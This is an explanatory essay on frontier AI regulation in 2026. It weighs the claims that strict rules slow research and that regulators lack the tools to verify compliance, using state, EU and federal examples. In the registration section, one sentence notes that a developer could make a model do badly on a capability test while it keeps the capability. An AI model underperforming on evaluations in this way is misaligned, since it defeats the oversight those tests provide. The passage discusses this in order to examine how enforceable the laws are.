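# Does strict AI regulation stifle innovation, and can it be enforced?

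## What strict AI regulation asks of developers, and the two arguments against it

Frontier AI regulation governs frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these laws identify such models, called frontier models, by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union included binding rules of this kind in its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Members of the US Congress have since proposed several bills and drafts, some of which would let the federal government stop a company from releasing a model.

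Strict AI regulation places binding duties on developers, backed by penalties. These duties can include compute reports, tests and audits, and the strictest laws would require government approval before a company trains or releases a model. Critics make two arguments against such laws. The first is that rules slow research and delay releases, and that the public loses more from the delay than it gains in safety. The second is that regulators do not yet have the methods to find out whether a developer has complied, even when the law requires reports, tests and audits. Critics who make this second argument consider it a bigger problem than the burden of the rules.

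The cost argument covers compliance cost, opportunity cost and regulatory uncertainty. Compliance cost is what a firm spends on paperwork and product changes to meet a rule. Opportunity cost is the value of what nobody built or used because the money or time went into compliance or waiting. A research tool that arrives a year late has an opportunity cost even if the firm spent nothing on compliance. Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what the rules are or how officials will apply and enforce them, and it can hold a company back even where the rule turns out to be mild. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised this sort of complaint about the RAISE Act when she signed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note, she objected in her signing memorandum that the text would impose broad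 obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments three months later.

The enforcement argument depends on technical enforceability, meaning whether a regulator can use currently available methods to find out if a developer has kept or broken a rule. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the argument bluntly. It says that simply funding the government to run the tests won't work because "the tests don't exist yet." It adds that people can learn a great deal by probing a model and still not know when they have probed enough to call it safe. The piece defends a federal bill on the ground that licensed private testers would build the missing science, so the argument is not made only by people who want less law.

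Neither argument implies the other. If a law made every developer announce a new model twelve months before releasing it, people could lose a great deal by having to wait, but anyone could check compliance by comparing two dates. If a law told developers to weigh the risk of catastrophe sincerely before each release, they could comply in one meeting, but no outsider could establish that they had been sincere. A duty to post a safety policy on a website is easy to meet and to check. A duty to prove that a model could never, under any prompting, help someone make a pathogen would be ruinously expensive to meet, and no finite set of tests could show a regulator that the developer had succeeded.

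The two arguments are a little in tension. If nobody can tell whether a company has followed a rule, the company can ignore it without spending money or losing time. Anyone who makes both arguments against the same rule therefore has to explain why a rule that can't be checked would still be costly. Perhaps conscientious firms comply while careless ones pretend to, or perhaps firms do more than the law requires because they cannot tell what an inspector would accept. The remedies differ too. A critic worried about cost will want fewer or lighter duties, whereas one worried about the difficulty of checking might keep the same duties and ask for a much better testing agency.

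### Duties from lightest to heaviest

"Strict" covers duties that have little in common. If one person attacks strict rules with licensing in mind and another defends a duty to publish a document, they are not really disagreeing. It helps to order the duties by how much of the developer's decision the state takes over. This is different from ordering them by cost or ease of checking, and a light duty with a short deadline may well cost more than a heavier one with a long deadline.

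Disclosure is the lightest requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary schemes and finds four obligations in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, assesses its model's risks, takes measures against them, and publishes the framework, often with redactions. In Illinois, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the framework must set out the thresholds by which the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, the precautions that follow, how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and how it makes sure that staff carry the framework out.

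The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines "catastrophic" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

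Under laws of this type, developers choose their own thresholds and must then abide by them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Incident reporting rules are ex post, meaning they apply after harm or a breach, whereas developers must meet ex ante rules before release. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet the AI Act, sets deadlines by type of incident: two days for a serious disruption of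 critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A testing duty requires evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The AI Act requires them for the largest models and lets developers run them themselves. In the United States, the government tests models before release by agreement with their developers. CSIS lists five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) that have arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Testers may have black-box access, where they see only a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box access, where they can also examine its internal workings.

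A test also needs a consequence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a scheme that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but give it no power to block one. The developer could release the model once a deadline had passed. The institute observes that such a scheme would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out.

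In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's models or practices against a stated standard. CSIS reports that drafts of both the California and New York laws required an audit or outside evaluation. Legislators removed the requirement from both, in New York after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept it.

A licensing law bars a company from releasing a model, or in some versions from training it, until a regulator approves, whereas an audit law allows release unless someone finds fault. Whether approval comes before release matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because regulators cannot recall the copies afterward.

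Some of the strictest proposals would limit the growth of AI capabilities. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in the House of Representatives, would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing new models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that CAISI could combine this power with a power to require human oversight, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. Going further, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence outright, and Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI "kill switch". *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators expected neither proposal to advance.

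### The laws and bills in December 2026

Most of the American texts apply above the same threshold of training compute, 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU sets its upper tier at 10^25, ten times lower, and its AI Office may also designate smaller models. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put three models above the American threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The state laws also consider the developer's size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has adopted California's revenue threshold, so the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year.

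In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came from the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an emergency power in the July text that would let federal officials restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. Trahan has since revised the bill.

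*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Law or bill | Covers | Main duties | Penalty or sanction | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
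| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Models from 10^23 FLOP; upper tier from 10^25 FLOP or by designation | All: technical documentation, copyright policy. Upper tier: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | CSIS; AI Act, Articles 101 and 113 |
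| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum; Morrison Foerster |
| New York RAISE Act | Same lines as California | Published framework, filings with the state, incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Final text signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Future of Privacy Forum; Morrison Foerster |
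| Illinois SB 315 | Same lines as California | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Levi and colleagues |
| Great American AI Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP and developers above $50 million revenue; more for large developers | Published framework, incident reports in 15 days, licensed outside verifiers every six months | Up to $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |
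| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Risk framework, incident reports, independent verification; government may block dangerous models | July text: up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power | Bill of July 2026, since revised; not law | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan; Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release, with independent verification | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Hashim and colleagues |
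| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on capability growth | Civil penalties, blocked releases, liability to third parties | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues; Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |

The enacted American laws are relatively light because stricter provisions were vetoed or cut. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a way to shut models down and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. New York's first text set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March 2026 amendment cut them to a tenth of those amounts. In CSIS's reading, the heaviest state proposals failed, and the ones closest to what companies already did became law. But Newsom also objected to SB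 1047's scope, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

The European rules are broader than the American ones but leave much of the detail to the Code of Practice. The code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. Industry said that even with these exceptions, this provision went beyond the Act.

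Illinois has the heaviest duty now in American law, an audit of whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's Act. The auditor, who must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, has to explain each deviation but does not have to judge whether the developer's framework is any good. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Under the Great American AI Act draft, federally licensed "independent verification organizations" would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate to the catastrophic risks. The July FRONTIER bill took the same approach for the largest developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it the most promising proposal to date because it avoids writing detailed technical standards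 into law.

The newer bills also differ on who should check the developers. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organizations, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* favors government evaluators for now, arguing that a private market for independent assurance does not exist yet. Without waiting for legislation, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If Congress passed SAFE, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model.

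A federal law can also preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act draft revived the idea more narrowly, with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the bar would most affect the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the bar would make it do more harm than good as written. The July FRONTIER bill also restricted the states. By December, Congress had moved away from preemption. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised one. Unless Congress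 returns to preemption, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit from January 2028, whether or not the federal bills pass.

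## The case that strict rules slow research and release

Most opponents of frontier laws do not claim that every rule does harm. In a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Joshua Levine accepts that some regulation does not hinder innovation, but argues that lawmakers examine the risks of a technology much more closely than the risks of regulating it. In Levine's view, the largest of those regulatory risks is the long-run opportunity cost, "the projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". Nobody can count products that were never built, so the argument depends heavily on showing how a rule would prevent them.

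Levine wrote about all kinds of state and local AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law have applied similar reasoning to frontier laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, objected to an early text of New York's RAISE Act because it would have required a yearly outside inspection of each large lab against "extensive and ambiguous" standards. New York dropped that provision, but Illinois has since enacted a similar one. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and leave the models' safety to federal bodies such as CAISI, though he was open to "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements.

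President Trump took up this argument in an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and for action against the most "onerous and excessive" state laws. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list them and make the states responsible ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier AI law.

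Some people who make the argument have money at stake. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that complying with 50 sets of rules "will slow us down". OpenAI trains frontier models and would have to follow the rules. Frazier and Thierer also quote a venture capital firm's warning that a patchwork of state laws would "cripple Little Tech", and Thierer's testimony cites articles from Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI start-ups. But the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York, who don't sell AI, have voiced the same worry about differing state laws. People with money at stake can be right about how rules slow work, but their estimates of how much deserve more suspicion.

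### Staff, money and fixed costs

The simplest way strict rules slow research is by taking up researchers' time. At a frontier developer, the people who write the safety framework, run the tests and answer the auditor's questions will often be researchers who would otherwise be working on models. The work can multiply if several states pass their own rules. Frazier and Thierer predicted that if a handful of states copied the early text of the RAISE Act, labs would need different auditors in different states, each applying different metrics.

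According to an opinion piece in Fortune, PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project, over twice its research and development costs. The company later went out of business, though the piece does not establish that compliance was the reason. A company that puts vehicles on public roads also faces different rules from one that trains a general-purpose model.

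Much of the cost of compliance barely changes with the size of the firm, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. A hypothetical law that cost every developer $2 million a year would take 40% of a $5 million budget and 0.02% of a $10 billion one.

Real estimates show a gentler version of the same pattern. Bentata and Bouzou (2026), in *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, a paper for the Montreal Economic Institute, cite a study for the European Commission on what the AI Act's management system for "high-risk" uses could cost. The upper figures were €240,000 for a business with one employee and €401,000 for a business with 100, or about 60 times as much per employee for the smaller business. (These are duties on uses such as recruitment software, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate.)

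The *Fortune* piece cites a model by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue stays the same, that start-up was already spending a tenth of it on compliance. Many software start-ups presumably spend less, so the same percentage rise would hurt them less.

Fixed costs also protect incumbents. Levine argues that large companies can absorb the expense and have the lobbyists to influence the rules, and expects audits and impact assessments to be the main source of this advantage. Altman's testimony counts slightly against this view, because if heavy rules shielded OpenAI from competitors, its chief executive would have some reason to welcome them. Still, a large company can dislike a rule that harms start-ups far more, and it can prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones for its own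 reasons.

### Waiting for approval

A law that requires approval before release delays developers and costs them money. Levine warns against making developers seek approval whenever they alter a model or someone puts it to a new use. Developers revise their models constantly, so requiring approval for every revision would delay them much more than requiring it once per major model. Thierer also objects in principle, testifying that prior approval treats developers as "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that nobody has yet suffered.

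Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, also argues that a law that delays experiments also delays safety improvements, because labs discover how to fix AI's flaws by trying things, making "small and diverse" errors, and learning from them. This is plausible for ordinary chatbot failures, but much less so for the events that frontier laws target, such as a weapon that kills more than 50 people, because the first error could be catastrophic.

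How much users lose by waiting depends on how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks.

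If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a law that held back every new model for six months would put users about 1.67 doublings (6 ÷ 3.6) behind, a factor of about 3.2. When the best model in existence could handle a 24-hour task, the best one on sale would manage about seven and a half hours.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that developers would otherwise have released their models immediately, and that the six months are added to any testing they already do. It also assumes that research continues at full speed during the wait. If developers need sales revenue or user feedback to build the next model, each wait also delays the following model, and the gap widens. The gap narrows if the regulator can test models during training.

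The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the multiple between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, but the multiple doesn't depend on them.

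It is harder to say what a user loses by being 3.2 times behind, because equal multiples of task length are not always equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The trend also fits some kinds of work better than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

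Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, comparing projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If the horizon on everyday work doubles only once a year, the same six-month wait would leave users with models whose horizon is a factor of 1.4 behind the newest. That would be a real loss, but it would not obviously outweigh a serious safety benefit.

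### Uncertainty and conflicting state rules

Investors also have to guess what rules a company will face several years from now. Frazier and Thierer point to terms in state bills, such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", whose meaning courts would have to settle case by case. Until they do, an investor can't tell whether a product will need a short document or a redesign, and may invest elsewhere. Thierer adds that the bills define "artificial intelligence" differently. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The high price of regulating AI*, calls this fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, quoted in Reason (2025), thinks a patchwork of state laws would impose substantial costs and still fail to protect consumers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (October 2026), the Cato analyst Londono asks for a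 single federal statute that overrides state law.

The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the size of the patchwork. By Levine's count, state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and fewer than 100 became law. According to the *Fortune* piece, they introduced more than 1,200 in 2025, and at least 145 passed. Many of the laws in Levine's survey order studies or prohibit deepfakes, and such laws have little effect on a company training a frontier model.

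The three state frontier laws are also fairly similar. They differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement, so a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. Thierer objects that one or two large states would then be setting policy for the whole country. This is a serious objection, but it is about who should decide, and it would apply even if compliance cost nothing.

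### Relocation and the race with China

Some opponents expect companies to leave. RealClearPolicy's opinion piece *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) says that the tangle of state bills "drives companies offshore". This is hard to reconcile with Thierer's complaint that firms nationwide will have to follow the strictest state's rules. If a law binds everyone who does business in California, a developer can't escape it by moving its offices unless it also gives up its Californian customers. Withholding a product is easier than moving a company, and Levine says that the AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching in Europe.

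The argument about China is that strict American rules would slow American developers, even if none moved abroad, while Chinese developers would not slow down, and the United States would lose its economic and military lead. In the executive order, Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Frazier and Thierer quote Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warning that the country must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

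The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A six-month ban on releasing a model would reduce the developer's sales, but the developer could still use the model for research, and the government could use it for defense. Limits on training or internal use, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, would slow the research itself and so affect a race with China much more directly. The argument also depends on the rules Chinese developers face at home. The *Fortune* piece concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" and attributes China's advantage to having the same rules everywhere. That is a good reason for Congress to replace fifty sets of rules with one, but not a reason to make that one lenient.

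Critics of strict rules point to Europe. Levine notes that 36 of the 50 largest technology companies are American and three are European. Bentata and Bouzou put private AI investment in 2024 at $29 billion in the United States and $1.5 billion in Europe. The AI Act cannot have contributed much to these gaps, because its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Europe's older data protection law is a more likely cause, and economists have measured its effects directly.

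### Rules that fix the wrong approach

Legislators may also write today's technical guesses into law. Frazier expects the "rigid definitions and thresholds" in the California and New York laws to hold up badly as AI changes. For example, if developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, dangerous models could fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP while less efficient and less capable ones remain covered. Londono, writing in the *Washington Examiner*, similarly warns of rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood".

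Bentata and Bouzou cite the AI Act as an example because it assigns risk levels partly by economic sector. A program that sorts résumés by education faces heavy requirements because recruitment is on the high-risk list. Video games are in the lowest risk class, so Bentata and Bouzou read the Act as placing no requirements on a program that studies players to get them addicted to buying things.

The American state laws are less exposed to this problem because they let developers write their own safety frameworks. But that freedom leaves the law vague. Legislators will be accused of rigidity if they define "reasonable care" precisely and of creating uncertainty if they don't. An expert agency could address this by setting the details and revising them, which is roughly what Thierer wants from CAISI.

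### Do exemptions for small firms answer the argument?

The $5 million company in the example above would be exempt from the main duties of every current American frontier AI law. For a company at the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, a $2 million cost is 0.4% of revenue. This is the main objection to the fixed-cost argument, and it is a strong one for the laws already enacted.

Opponents can reply that the rules still burden small firms through the models they build on. A start-up that sells legal software may rent its model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it pays more if their costs rise. Paperwork would add very little, since a developer with a $10 billion budget could pass on the whole $2 million by raising its prices about 0.02%, and software that automates compliance may reduce even that. Delay would hurt more, because a start-up that needs a better model waits the full six months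 along with everyone else. Small firms would lose still more if a developer responded to a law by keeping a model's weights private, since many of them could not afford to train a substitute. The exemption therefore protects small firms well from disclosure rules but hardly at all from licensing.

A start-up may also grow large enough for the duties to apply, and investors may take that into account years earlier. The size of this effect also depends on where the threshold is. The Great American AI Act draft would set its lower revenue threshold at $50 million, where the same $2 million would be 4% of revenue, enough to matter to a young, unprofitable company.

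## The case that enforcement, not cost, is what limits any law on frontier models

Congress can lower the cost of a law by shortening the reports, raising the revenue threshold or paying for the audits itself, but it can't supply a test that tells careful developers from careless ones if nobody has invented one. People who make the enforcement argument think this is the real limit on frontier laws, because without such a test, a law changes the behavior only of developers who choose to obey it.

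Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, give the fullest version of the argument in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They ask whether engineers agree on a method for doing what a proposal demands (technical feasibility) and whether the government has the staff and organization to carry it out (institutional feasibility). They argue that a law that ignores these limits may turn out to be "window dressing" or do actual harm. But they don't claim that enforcement is a bigger problem than cost, and they also worry that licensing would shut out small firms.

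### Five steps

To enforce a rule, a regulator has to identify the developers it covers, observe what they did, measure the property the law regulates, judge whether the result breaks the rule, and act on that judgment.

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that would substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Officials first need to know who is training models that powerful. Then they need to find out which model a developer released and how the developer modified it beforehand. They also need a test of how much the model helps an untrained person, and someone has to decide how much help counts as substantial. Finally, they have to issue a fine or an order that courts will uphold.

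A law can fail at any of these steps, even the ones that look easy. The US government, for example, had trouble identifying AI systems that it ran itself. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and that the border agency at first left out its facial recognition system.

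Regulators can also fail to penalize violations that are easy to detect. Sponsors of clinical trials must post their results in a federal database, so officials can see who hasn't. Yet a study of a sample of trials, which Guha and colleagues cite, found almost 55% in violation. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. AI regulators may not yet have been given the job of checking for violations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators and found no text that assigned any of them, including the EU's AI Office, to monitor a prohibition.

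A regulator can also be fairly good at every step and still miss many violations. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed in 0.9^5 of cases, or about 59%, so roughly two violations in five would go unpunished.

In practice the failures are related. The regulator catches 90% of violations if it fails on the same cases at every step, but only 50% if every failure falls on a different case. An agency with too few engineers will probably measure and judge the same models badly, which raises the share of violations it catches from 59% toward 90%.

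More worryingly, developers also react to the regulator. A developer that wants to break the rule will look for the weakest step. An agency that correctly observes 90% of developers may be missing exactly the 10% with something to hide, in which case its success rate against real violators is far below 59%. Also, if officials never fine anyone, developers have less reason to report honestly, so the agency observes less.

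### Where disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing fail

Disclosure laws are easy to write because the developer does the work, but someone has to check what the developer discloses. Guha and colleagues compare proposals for AI "nutrition labels" with food labels. In 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry, and both federal agencies responsible for labels gave up testing random samples decades ago. The law was weak for lack of effort, since any competent laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal. Some AI disclosures are harder to check because even the developer may not know why a model gave a certain answer or what harms a project will cause.

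Registration depends on identifying the right models. Guha and colleagues, like Frazier, doubt that a compute threshold can identify them for long. Companies also design products to fall just under a legal limit. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones it could still sell. A developer could similarly adjust a model to do badly on a capability test while keeping the capability. A model below the limit on release may also cross it later, when someone trains it further or connects it to other software.

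A licensing agency has to assess a model before its release. Car regulators can test cars because they know roughly how cars crash and can simulate it, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to simulate. The agency must also decide when an update is big enough to need a new license. The Food and Drug Administration has begun to let manufacturers get some planned changes to medical devices that use AI approved in advance, but each of the 950 such devices it had approved by August 2024 does one narrow job. Stanford HAI's brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that the agency, the criteria and the standards for a licensing system would take months or years to set up.

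Auditors need a standard to judge against. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice postponed enforcement because so many people asked what an audit had to include. The final rule, in April 2023, required auditors to calculate simple ratios comparing how often the software selects people from different groups. In 2024, Guha and colleagues could find no agreed measure for catastrophic risk.

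Not all of this applies to frontier laws. Guha and colleagues wrote about AI of every kind, before California, New York or Illinois had a frontier law. They feared, for example, that registration would overwhelm officials, since one popular website hosted more than 120,000 models. But the American compute threshold covered only three models in May 2026. Their worry about staff still applies, because an agency needs specialists to examine even three models, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

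### Research on the missing tools

Neel Guha also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which gives a name to the field that would fill this gap by supplying regulators' tools. Technical AI governance uses technical analysis and tools to help people make and enforce decisions about AI, whereas safety research tries to make the systems themselves safer.

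Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems into a grid. The rows are six capacities: assessing systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry. The columns are what these capacities apply to: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. In the cell for verification and compute, for instance, the problem is to confirm what job a set of chips was running.

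The grid covers most of the five steps. Monitoring the industry helps a regulator identify developers, access and verification help it observe them, assessment is measurement, and a precise technical requirement makes judging easier. Acting depends mostly on law and political will. Reuel and colleagues say that the tools to carry out governance proposals are often lacking, but they take no position on which proposals are desirable and don't claim that anyone can build the tools. Their catalog is good evidence that the gap exists, but not of how soon it will close.

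Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose giving much of the compliance work to software. They argue that human experts can't keep up because AI systems change so often that one may be different by the time its assessment is finished. In their design, a program called the Inspector checks an AI system against the law and reports each violation. A second program, the Mechanic, repairs the fault, perhaps by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and then runs the Inspector again.

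If this automation worked, it would help with cost as well as enforcement. Marino and Lane cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and most of that presumably pays for people. But they offer only a blueprint and a way to score future programs, not a working Inspector. The Inspector would also depend on facts from people whom there is no reason to trust, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying such facts without direct access is an open problem. Automation also wouldn't settle what a vague rule means. A program can quickly check whether a developer filed a report within 72 hours, but someone still has to define "substantial" help with a weapon.

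Researchers who study treaties have examined the problem of observation most thoroughly, because they assume that a government may be trying to hide something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared uses of large-scale compute are what it says they are, and establish that it has no undeclared ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

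Independent checks help because their miss rates multiply. If each check misses 10% of violations, two together miss only 1%. A regulator with two such checks at each of the five steps would succeed in 0.99^5 of cases, or about 95%, instead of 59% with one.

The checks available now rely on people. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but expect countries to be able to get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes much the same distinction and identifies secret data centers as the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that existing treaty proposals focus more on controlling known computing capacity than on finding undeclared capacity. Undeclared capacity matters less for a state law on frontier developers, which are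 mostly well-known companies with products to sell.

### Wait, or legislate to build the tools

People who agree that regulators lack the tools draw opposite conclusions. One is that legislators should hold back. Stanford HAI tells policymakers to consider feasibility and trade-offs "before rushing into regulation", and Guha and colleagues caution against immediately adopting heavy rules. Their advice amounts to delaying licensing more than delaying all legislation, since they also recommend a partly mandatory system for reporting harmful incidents and a public body to oversee private auditors.

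The Trump administration has tried to build some capacity without imposing duties. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. His reason was the cost of regulation, but someone who thinks enforcement is the real limit might choose much the same policy.

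The Washington Examiner opinion piece on the missing tests and Americans for Responsible Innovation both conclude the opposite, that legislators should act now because the tools are missing. They disagree about whether private or government testers should come first.

The history of accounting supports their argument. Guha and colleagues recount that American companies had financial audits from the mid-nineteenth century, but the country standardized its accounting only in the twentieth, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the 1929 crash. New York City likewise worked out what a bias audit was only after passing a law that required one.

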